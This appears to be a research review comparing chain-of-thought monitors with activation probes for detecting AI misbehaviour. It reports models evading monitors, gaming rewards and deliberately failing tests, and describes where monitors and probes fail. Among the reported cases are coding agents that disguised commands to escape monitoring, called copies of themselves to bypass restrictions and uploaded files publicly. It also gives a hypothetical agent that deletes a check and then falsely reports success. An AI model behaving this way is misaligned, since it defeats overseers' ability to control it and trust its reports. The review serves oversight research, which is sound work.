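Of the 10,506 responses that followed the hint, 55.4% mentioned it in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, and 11.8% (1,236) mentioned it nowhere. These groups make up about 17% and 3.5% of all responses. A CoT monitor would have evidence of the hint in the first group, but someone who sees only the final answer would not. A probe might help with the second group, where a CoT monitor would lack that evidence.

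That number is a rough estimate. Young counts a response as influenced whenever it matches the hint's wrong answer, so the 1,236 could include ordinary mistakes that the model would have made without the hint and that involve no influence to report. The keyword search also misses paraphrases, which inflates the count, but words on Young's list such as "pattern" and "source" can appear for unrelated reasons, which lowers it. The share with no mention anywhere ranged from 2.4% for a professor's opinion to about 38% for visual patterns, though the visual-pattern group had only 186 responses.

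Omitting the hint from the final answer isn't always concealment either. None of GPT-OSS's 819 hint-following answers mentioned the hint, but many were a single letter. In a more troubling case, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included medical evidence for one option, but its answer supported the hinted one with a detailed physiological argument that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

Young proposes monitoring in three tiers, checking the answer first, then the reasoning, and then the activations for cases that neither text reveals. Young trained no probes, so the third tier is untested, and the closest evidence for it is Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment on much smaller models. The probe would also have to examine more responses than one would expect from the 11.8% figure. A developer doesn't know in advance which responses a hint has influenced, so the probe would have to check every response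 that doesn't mention a hint, including the many that no hint affected.

### Following a probe's score through the reasoning

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, looked at cases where the reasoning appeared safe but the response was harmful. Across seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this happened in 3% to 12% of responses, depending on the model and dataset. In one example, a user asked for ideas for prank calls. The model reasoned that its suggestions had to be harmless, then proposed pretending to be a stranded hiker in need of help. An automatic classifier rated the reasoning safe and the response harmful. This looks more like a failure to follow its own reasoning than a hidden plan.

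The experimenters computed a probe's score at every token of the prompt and the reasoning to track how it changed. Scores based on single tokens were too erratic to follow, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore had the probe extract a set of features from each token and keep each feature's highest value so far. The overall score can still fall, because some features count as evidence against harm. These probes predicted harmful responses with an average AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 72.0% for probes that read only the last token.

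Language models that judged the written reasoning scored between 66% and 88%. However, the judges did not receive the user's request, while the probe read the activations of both the request and the reasoning. Whether a request is dangerous is a strong clue to how harmful the response will be, so the comparison doesn't show that activations reveal more than a monitor could learn from reading both the request and the reasoning.

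Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shape of the curve, including its trend, its largest drop and its final value. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the original probe's AUROC was below 70%, the second classifier raised it by an average of 21.7 points. It added little where the original probe was already strong. The timing of the score may not explain the whole improvement, because the second classifier learned from the models' actual behaviour, whereas the original probe learned from existing datasets of harmful and harmless text.

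When safe-looking reasoning preceded a harmful response, both methods caught the response only about 40% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. The second classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but there were too few such cases to establish a difference.

### A suspicion the model does not voice

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Evaluators want to know about this suspicion even if the model doesn't write it down, but they have no reliable labels for training a probe, because nobody can observe what a model believes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that needs no labels. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a few paragraphs of text, whereas a probe scores it for one property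 chosen in advance.

The autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse, and the verbalizer earns a lower reward. In the finished autoencoders, the squared error was between 20% and 40% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation.

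This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. The descriptions still contain made-up details. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king who isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

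Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one investigation, an early version of the model had replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user being a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, which it could check independently of the descriptions. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages.

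The descriptions also indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested without writing this in its output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach's commentary on Anthropic's work, reports that the method showed this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't compare such results with the model's true beliefs, so they checked whether the results changed in the expected direction. Signs of suspicion were more common in evaluations than in real user traffic, and became less common when the team made the inputs more realistic. The team concludes that the method can identify unstated suspicion.

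In both checks, the activations might represent only that a text looks artificial, and the verbalizer, a language model that can itself recognise tests, might add the word "evaluation". The checks therefore show that the measure responds to test-like inputs, but not that Claude had concluded it was in a test or that this affected its behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description corresponded to something that affected the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse and cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings,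 although the intervention succeeded only about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured a plan the model was using. A comparable test for evaluation awareness would edit the suspicion out of the description and check whether the model behaved differently.

### Decodable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property in a form the probe can extract. It doesn't show that the model's later computation uses that information. Calling the information a belief, in the sense of something that drives behaviour, requires further evidence.

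Mirtaheri and Belkin trained another set of probes to identify the hinted option from the activations at the end of the reasoning. For Qwen and Gemma, these probes were right more than 86% of the time, and they remained accurate when the model's final answer didn't follow the hint. Probes can therefore detect a hint that didn't change the answer. In Qwen's responses to MMLU questions with an expert's hint, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the model may also be gathering everything in the prompt that could affect the answer, including a hint it is about to reject.

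The direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, as in the couplet experiment. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know whether the features their probes rely on have any causal role in motivated reasoning. For settled answers, forced answering gives partial evidence of use. It shows that the model can already act on the information the probe finds, but not that it would have kept that answer if it had gone on thinking. Boppana and colleagues also tried accepting the probe's prediction as soon as its confidence reached 95%. On MMLU this preserved 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens, so the rest of the reasoning seldom improved the result.

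A monitor doesn't necessarily need causal evidence, because a feature that always accompanies misbehaviour can predict it even if the model never uses that feature. But a probe may have learned a cue that accompanies misbehaviour only in its training data, such as the topic or style of the prompt. This may have happened with one of the probes in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' experiments, a harmfulness probe for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. It scored an AUROC of 86% on test data from the same source as its training data but only 31% on another safety dataset, where it usually gave harmful responses lower scores than harmless ones.

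Their experiments on mathematics raise a similar doubt. The classifier predicted wrong answers almost as well from the first 5% of the reasoning as from all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this to mean that faulty reasoning is unstable from the start. But a model has often had little chance to make a mistake in the first 5%, so the classifier may just be detecting that the problem is difficult.

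One way to test whether a probe is only detecting cues in the prompt is to sample many responses to the same prompt and check whether the probe separates the bad ones from the good ones. A probe that uses only activations from before the reasoning can't pass this test, because those activations are identical for every response. Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probe can therefore estimate how likely a prompt is to produce motivated reasoning, but it can't predict which responses will contain it.

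## What can the written reasoning show that a probe cannot?

A probe scores one property that its builder chose in advance. A person or a second model reading the chain of thought can find a plan, an excuse or a way of cheating that nobody had thought to look for.

### What a monitor gains from words

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow data pipeline. The agent writes in its reasoning that checking the records takes most of the time, so it will delete the check and tell the user that every record still passes. A monitor that sees only actions can't detect the deletion until the agent issues the command, and the deletion may look like a reasonable optimisation. A CoT monitor can raise an alarm before the command runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who build probes, acknowledge this advantage of reading an agent's hidden reasoning. A probe can also give an early warning, but the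 developer can learn from the text which command to block.

Text can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has trained a detector for. When Guan and colleagues gave a model an impossible coding task, it considered tampering with the program's clock and noted that this was "arguably cheating". A CoT monitor with a general instruction to look for cheating can recognise this even if the developer didn't know about the trick. A reward-hacking probe trained on agents that edit tests may or may not respond to clock tampering, and its developer would need examples to find out.

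A reviewer who receives an alarm can check the passage that caused it. In another of Guan and colleagues' tests, the experimenters asked a model a question about a chart but removed the image. If the model writes in its reasoning that there is no chart and that it will guess, the reviewer can confirm in the log that the image is missing. If the monitor misread a joke or a hypothetical, the reviewer can quickly dismiss the alarm. Because a chain of thought can describe the model's actions inaccurately, the passage is only a lead to follow up.

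A developer can also change what a CoT monitor looks for by rewriting its prompt. If agents start uploading company files to public websites, the developer can add a sentence about uploads to the prompt and rerun the monitor on last month's transcripts the same day, without first collecting labelled examples.

But a reworded prompt is in effect a new detector, and its error rates can be very different. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested four wordings of a prompt that asked Llama-3.1-8B to spot malicious instructions, including ones hidden in emails and other documents. Depending on the wording, the model caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden instructions, with false-positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. The most sensitive version, which told the model to act as a security analyst, flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Larger models may be less affected by wording,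 but a developer still has to retest the monitor after every rewrite.

### Measuring the advantage

Guan and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, built a set of tests to measure how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning. According to OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the set has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The main difficulty was knowing the right answer, since nobody can directly observe why a model did something, so they used three kinds of evaluation to get around this.

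In an intervention evaluation, the experimenters change one thing in the prompt and measure how the model's behaviour changes. For example, they add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and the monitor has to detect whether the diagnosis influenced the answer.

A process evaluation uses problems that have only a few known solutions. In one problem, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from how far it travels before it decays. Experts listed the ideas from relativity that could lead to the answer. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find that idea in the written reasoning.

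An outcome-property evaluation relies on behaviour that the experimenters can verify from the result. For example, if an agent's code passes all the tests for an impossible coding task, the agent must have cheated. These evaluations also include tasks in which the experimenters secretly instruct the agent to sabotage a project, such as a copy of OpenAI's own code.

Guan and colleagues' usual score, recall times the share of harmless cases passed, needs an adjustment for intervention evaluations, because some models would have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose a model chooses option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint that points to D. The hint then accounts for at least

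(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

of the D answers in the hinted condition. A monitor that flags 60% of these answers gets an adjusted recall of 0.60 / 0.71, or 0.85. Suppose it also correctly passes 90% of the hinted responses that did not choose D and 98% of all responses without a hint. Its score is

0.85 × √(0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.80.

The adjustment is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random, it also chooses D 85% of the time, but the hint causes 94% of those answers. A monitor that flagged only 71% of them would have an adjusted recall of 100% while missing about a quarter of the answers the hint caused.

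Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that read only actions and answers in almost every setting OpenAI studied. The advantage grew when monitors were allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that the text contained evidence they missed when they reasoned for less time. The comparison may be biased, because every monitor was an OpenAI model and might read the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning of the models tested, though its actions were relatively easy to monitor.

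Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, even when OpenAI compared the same model at different effort settings. OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. At similar capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model takes more computation and may slightly reduce capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each size only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

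Guan and colleagues also followed two models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Monitorability rose early in training and then mostly held steady, though it dipped notably partway through for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability largely tracked the length of the reasoning.

If the original reasoning is too short, a developer can ask the model for more. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This helped most when the model had reasoned little at first. Giving the monitor only the model's reply helped less. The models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies to the user.

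Monitors did very poorly on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model judged whether the narrator of a personal anecdote was in the wrong, and in some versions the prompt included the user's opinion. Monitors seldom detected when this opinion had influenced the verdict. Bürger and colleagues similarly found that a patient's sex could influence a diagnosis without appearing in the reasoning as a factor.

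Agents with broken tools also got past the monitors. Such an agent only has to claim that it completed the task, which takes little reasoning. In the sabotage tests, however, some of the monitors' apparent errors came from the labels. Monitors flagged agents that had tried and failed to sabotage the project, but these cases were originally labeled harmless.

These results are for models released in 2025, and newer models have since changed the picture, with GPT-6 Astra showing reduced monitorability.

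### Monitoring OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. GPT-5.4 Thinking read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. A destructive command takes seconds, so a review on this schedule can limit further damage but can't stop the command.

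The monitor found agents that disguised commands to get around monitoring, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. Some also tried to manipulate users with planted instructions. In one case, an automated script sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began writing its own instructions to the "user", including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. Someone labelling data for a probe would struggle to anticipate such a case, but anyone who reads the transcript can see that something has gone wrong.

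OpenAI concluded that its agents could be too quick to work around restrictions to finish a task. It had found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance in real use, but that finding came four months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, as well as others. That is reassuring but doesn't establish its recall, because employees report only what they notice. Testing it against agents trained to hide their reasoning was still a priority for future work. A model that checks others from the same company may also share their flaws. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several monitors on each transcript, including older models. The findings don't show how much the chain of thought added, because an attempted upload is also visible in the agent's actions.

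### A probe answers the question in its labels

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are designed to detect only knowing falsehoods. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database and reports the deletion. A perfect version of this probe would give the report a low score because the report is honest. The probe also isn't designed to detect true statements that mislead the user. To catch the deletion or a misleading truth, a developer needs another probe or another kind of monitor.

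A lie detector may also have learned the wrong cue. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception. In one test, a model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to recognise whether an answer follows instructions, instead of whether it is true, will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. Two similar tests check whether a probe is tracking how likely the model is to give an answer, or what the character the model is playing believes.

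All eight failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the correct answer conflicts with the instructions. This probe passed all three tests, so better training data can fix these particular failures. But the builder has to think of a misleading cue before adding examples that rule it out.

A reviewer who receives only a high score cannot easily tell whether the probe has detected a lie or one of these cues. Fomin tried to explain probe scores with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. An explanation lists the features that contributed most to the score. To find out which features could be trusted, Fomin retrained the probe repeatedly, leaving out one dataset each time, and checked how much each feature's weight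 changed. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing, so it probably reflected something peculiar to that dataset. Of the 50 most important features, 28% lost at least half their weight on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% did on Gemma-3-27B. An explanation based on such features could mislead the reviewer.

### When the data changes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that probes can fail badly on unfamiliar data. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests using activations at the last token of the prompt, in seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe, trained on one dataset of harmless requests and one of harmful requests, correctly classified more than 98% of new examples from the same datasets.

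They then tested the probes on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and the probes recognised between 0% and 30.5% of them. On an unfamiliar set of harmless requests, the probes were right 79% to 95% of the time. The probes therefore tended to treat unfamiliar requests as harmless, and missing a harmful request is the more dangerous mistake for a monitor.

The team tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests with something innocent and keeping the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the team rephrased the same innocent requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the phrasing had caused most of the errors. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to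 "kill" a Python process.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether HarmBench requests were harmful, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 99.5% of the time. The models could recognise the harm, but the probes had failed to extract this information. A text monitor can use it directly, at least for openly harmful requests. It does less well when an attack is hidden inside a document. In Fomin's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe caught 68% of hidden instructions at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while prompting the model with the best practical wording caught 46%.

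Wang and colleagues' training data made failure likely because each class came from only one source, so a probe could separate the classes by learning to recognise the source. The usual reply is that larger and more varied training sets prevent this, and there is some evidence for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes' performance on sabotage tests was still improving when they reached the full training set of roughly 153,000 examples.

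Even when a probe is trained on varied data, it does worse on datasets it has not seen. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe reached an AUROC of 99.6% when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUROC fell to 91.2%. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Seven standard methods for improving performance on new data changed the results by less than two points in either direction.

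The individual results behind these averages vary enormously. On one dataset of attacks against agents, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9%, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 29 datasets. The best average AUROC was 91.8% on held-out data, compared with 99.8% on familiar data, and accuracy on one held-out dataset was below 3%. This is partly because all the scores can shift up or down on new data. The old threshold then no longer separates bad cases from harmless ones, though the probe may still rank the bad cases higher.

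Adding training data improves a probe only if the data varies in the right way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that differences in the topic and form of the true and false statements used for training explained only 2.5% of the variation in how well probes detected deception.

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) found in an experiment with generated conversations that the kind of variety a probe needs depends on what it has to detect. To reach half of its eventual improvement, a probe for high-stakes situations typically needed 22 examples, while a probe for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed 164. Both learned from roughly 10 examples within any one kind of conversation, but they differed in how well they transferred to other kinds. On real conversations, a high-stakes probe trained on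 one kind scored an AUROC of 87% on the others, while an instruction probe scored only 59%. For example, learning to detect unjustified refusals does little to help a probe detect embellished summaries, even though both are failures to follow instructions.

Sabotage may well be similar, since deleting a backup and planting a subtle bug have little in common on the surface, though Checkervarty did not test this. A developer could add examples of both to the training set. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that their training set is largely artificial and that false positives may be a problem in real use. Developers also cannot collect examples of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined, so a probe will catch such misbehaviour only if the network represents it in much the same way as something in the training data.

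## What happens to each signal when the reasoning becomes less informative?

A chain of thought can become less useful to a monitor even if nobody trains the model to hide anything. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Loss of Oversight* for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They call the chain of thought the most informative signal monitors have today, but they expect further training and new designs to erode it. They consider methods that read activations a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

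### Shorter reasoning

Every token of reasoning costs money, so developers have a reason to train models to write less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers with fewer tokens and measured how its reasoning changed. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer) and from 0 to 4 for legibility. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so reasoning with a coverage of 1 and a legibility of 4 scores √(1 × 4) = 2.

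After 200 training steps, the average score fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These scores are a judge's ratings of ordinary problem-solving, so they don't show how much misbehaviour a monitor would miss.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests such as impossible coding tasks and medical questions that include a patient's own opinion, using the same three kinds of monitor as Guan and colleagues. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol, more often wrote almost nothing, and scored lower on monitorability in nearly every test environment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra's monitorability has decreased, but doesn't say by how much. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes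 the card as calling the change "a substantial decrease".

OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length to find out whether length explained the difference. Most of the gap closed once Astra's reasoning was long enough, but it remained in the tests involving patients' opinions and destructive actions. OpenAI also found some of Astra's wording more ambiguous and harder to read, though it doesn't take this as proof of deliberate obfuscation.

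Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's, but only part of the difference was a real improvement. Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion, which helped the monitor. In two other environments, Astra scored higher mainly because the monitor had made mistakes about Sol. The monitor that read everything still generally did worse on Astra, so clearer actions did not make up for the missing reasoning.

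Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90 cases, while Astra misbehaves 75 times and the monitor catches 45. Flags would halve, but misbehaviour would fall by only a quarter. A developer therefore needs to know how the monitor's recall has changed before treating fewer flags as better behaviour.

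### More computation without text

OpenAI attributes the shorter reasoning partly to Astra's ability to do more before it has to write anything down. AISI measured this ability by having models answer mathematics problems without a chain of thought. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for problems that the model gets right half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

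*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports a broader test with 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few difficult tasks to find the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The best estimate from the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to beyond the range of the test. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every task. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

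A commenter objected that the result depends on these invented failures, and that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. When the researchers varied the number and length of the imaginary tasks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also imprecise, because that model's estimate of 3.0 minutes has an interval of under one minute to 62 minutes.

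Individual benchmark scores are better evidence of a change. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. The gains were uneven, with scores rising from 44% to 100% on questions about cause and effect but only from 3% to 15% on KenKen number puzzles. A single time horizon is therefore weak evidence of whether Astra could plan a particular kind of sabotage without writing out its reasoning.

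The researchers also tested whether adding tokens with no useful content helped. They added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem, and Astra's score rose by about 12 points from a baseline of 77%. The network computes new activations at each number and can apparently use them to work on the answer. Someone reading the text would see only counting. A probe could read the activations at those tokens, though the experiment didn't include one.

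### Control over the written reasoning

A model with enough control over its chain of thought could keep incriminating material out of it. CoT-Control, a benchmark published in March 2026, measures an early sign of this ability. As OpenAI describes it, each of the more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters or to add a certain word to every sentence. The score is the share of responses in which the reasoning follows the instruction, so a low score is good for monitoring. The 13 models in the original study scored between roughly 0.1% and 15.4%, which means the models rarely showed this kind of control.

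Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared its models at similar lengths. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. These figures cover only question-answering tasks and one range of lengths, so they aren't directly comparable with the March scores. In AISI's own test, Astra also complied more often than Sol, in 93% of samples compared with 48%.

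A high score weakens the argument that a model couldn't conceal its motives if it tried. It doesn't show that the model does conceal them, since writing in lowercase hides nothing. In adversarial tests, Astra evaded monitors better than Sol did, mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. It is investigating activation monitoring as one of them, because it expects to lose much of its confidence in its current monitors if future models show similar declines. The probe results on other models' unfaithful reasoning are a good reason to test probes on Astra, but they don't show that probes would catch what Astra leaves out of its chain of thought.

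### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to misbehave without teaching it to write about the misbehaviour. This can happen if the reward differs from what the developer wants, which is hard to avoid in complex tasks. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, created three tasks with a known mismatch:

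- **Length:** The prompt sets a word limit, but the flawed reward favours answers that exceed it.
- **Judging:** The model scores two responses that people liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The flawed reward favours a higher score for Gemini.
- **Coding:** The model solves programming problems with ten tests each. The flawed reward favours code that passes some of the tests and fails others.

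The experiment used three open-weight models, two from the GPT-OSS family and one from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. One copy of each model trained on the flawed reward and another on the correct one. Both copies received the same prompts, so a monitor couldn't succeed by spotting a planted hint. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the prompt, the intended goal and the reasoning, but not the output.

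By the end of training, the models with the flawed reward hacked it in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for the other models. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. It averaged 0.13 on Guan and colleagues' adjusted score, where a perfect monitor gets 1.

The reasoning usually stuck to the task as the prompt described it. On the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing the GPT-4.1 mini monitor with the more capable GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average score by only 0.09 and made no difference on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

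This failure also occurred without a contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on the length task fell only from 0.21 to 0.19.

In another experiment, a model that hadn't learned the hack received reasoning from the length task. Some of this reasoning only listed many topics to cover, while some openly stated an aim to exceed the limit. The model wrote overlong answers about equally often in both cases. The lists of topics therefore contained evidence that the answer would be too long, but in a form that the monitor didn't recognise.

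The paper's main results are scores at the end of training, although its title suggests a decline. Yan and Hewitt report that monitorability stayed low while hacking increased. In most cases, the models seem never to have learned to write about the hack, rather than to have stopped doing so. The results overstate the practical danger in two of the tasks, because a word count would expose the overlong answers and a full set of tests would expose the faulty code. The bias towards Gemini is more worrying, since any single score could pass for an honest opinion.

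Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to work out what the reward favours and teach the model to state it. A language model examines outputs that earned high and low rewards during the first training run and proposes descriptions of the reward. Yan and Hewitt keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward. They then start training again with the description in half of the prompts. They leave it out when they update the model, so the model learns to state the aim without being told.

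This raised the monitor's recall from 18% to 85% and the adjusted score from 0.13 to 0.37. The models still hacked the reward 79% of the time, so the method mainly made the hacking easier to detect. It also requires a second training run and causes some false alarms. On the judging task, for example, the description of the correct reward included an instruction to aim for a tie "regardless of response quality", which the monitor flagged as suspicious.

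### Training the reasoning to be informative

Anwar and colleagues take a more general approach, which requires no description of the reward or the misbehaviour. They reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For a prompt x, the model produces several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for one pair is

r = (1/|o|) × [ln π(o | x, z) − ln((1/n) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ))],

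where |o| is the output's length in tokens, π is the probability that the model gives to the output, and z₁ to zₙ are all the chains of thought it wrote for that prompt. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after the other three. The average of all four is 0.4, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. If the output had a probability of 0.4 after all four, the reward would be 0, because it wouldn't matter which reasoning the model had written.

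A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless-looking sentences stand for particular actions. To discourage this, the training penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. It also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the samples, so that it mainly encourages the model to improve the uninformative ones.

When applied to GPT-OSS-120B's shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. It also partly repaired a model that had learned to conceal cheating while training against a monitor. The third test used a customer-support model that had learned from artificial documents to deny product defects. The method reduced the model's denial rate from 56% to 25% and raised the monitor's recall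 on the remaining denials from 40% to 93%.

In the same paper, Anwar and colleagues tested an activation probe on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose reasoning they hadn't degraded. They cut off the reasoning at several points, let the model continue to an answer, and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. Two CoT monitors predicted the label from the question and the reasoning up to the cut, and a linear probe predicted it from the activation at the last token before the cut. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, before and after the new training. Random guessing would score 50%.

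| Safety benchmark | GPT-4.1 nano as CoT monitor | Qwen3.5-35B as CoT monitor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

All three detectors improved on every benchmark, and all three gained most on HarmBench, which suggests that they depend on something in common. The probe's input is activations that the network computes from the reasoning so far, so if the reasoning reaches a clearer decision to refuse, the activations are likely to reflect it.

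The answers may also have become more predictable. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer half the time after a certain passage of reasoning. Neither the text nor the activations up to that point determines which answer will follow, so no monitor can be right more than half the time on average. If training ties the answer more closely to the reasoning, so that 90% of the continuations are unsafe, the limit rises to 90% for both kinds of monitor.

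By the same logic, both signals should get worse if the reasoning has less to do with the answer. Anwar and colleagues never applied the probe to a model with degraded reasoning, so they didn't test this. The training also made unsafe answers less common on two of the benchmarks, so the detectors had somewhat different cases to classify before and after.

### What a probe loses when the model writes less

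A probe doesn't need readable text, but some of its evidence comes from the activations at the reasoning tokens. If a model shortens its reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 50, the probe loses 95% of those activations. How much this matters depends on why the reasoning got shorter.

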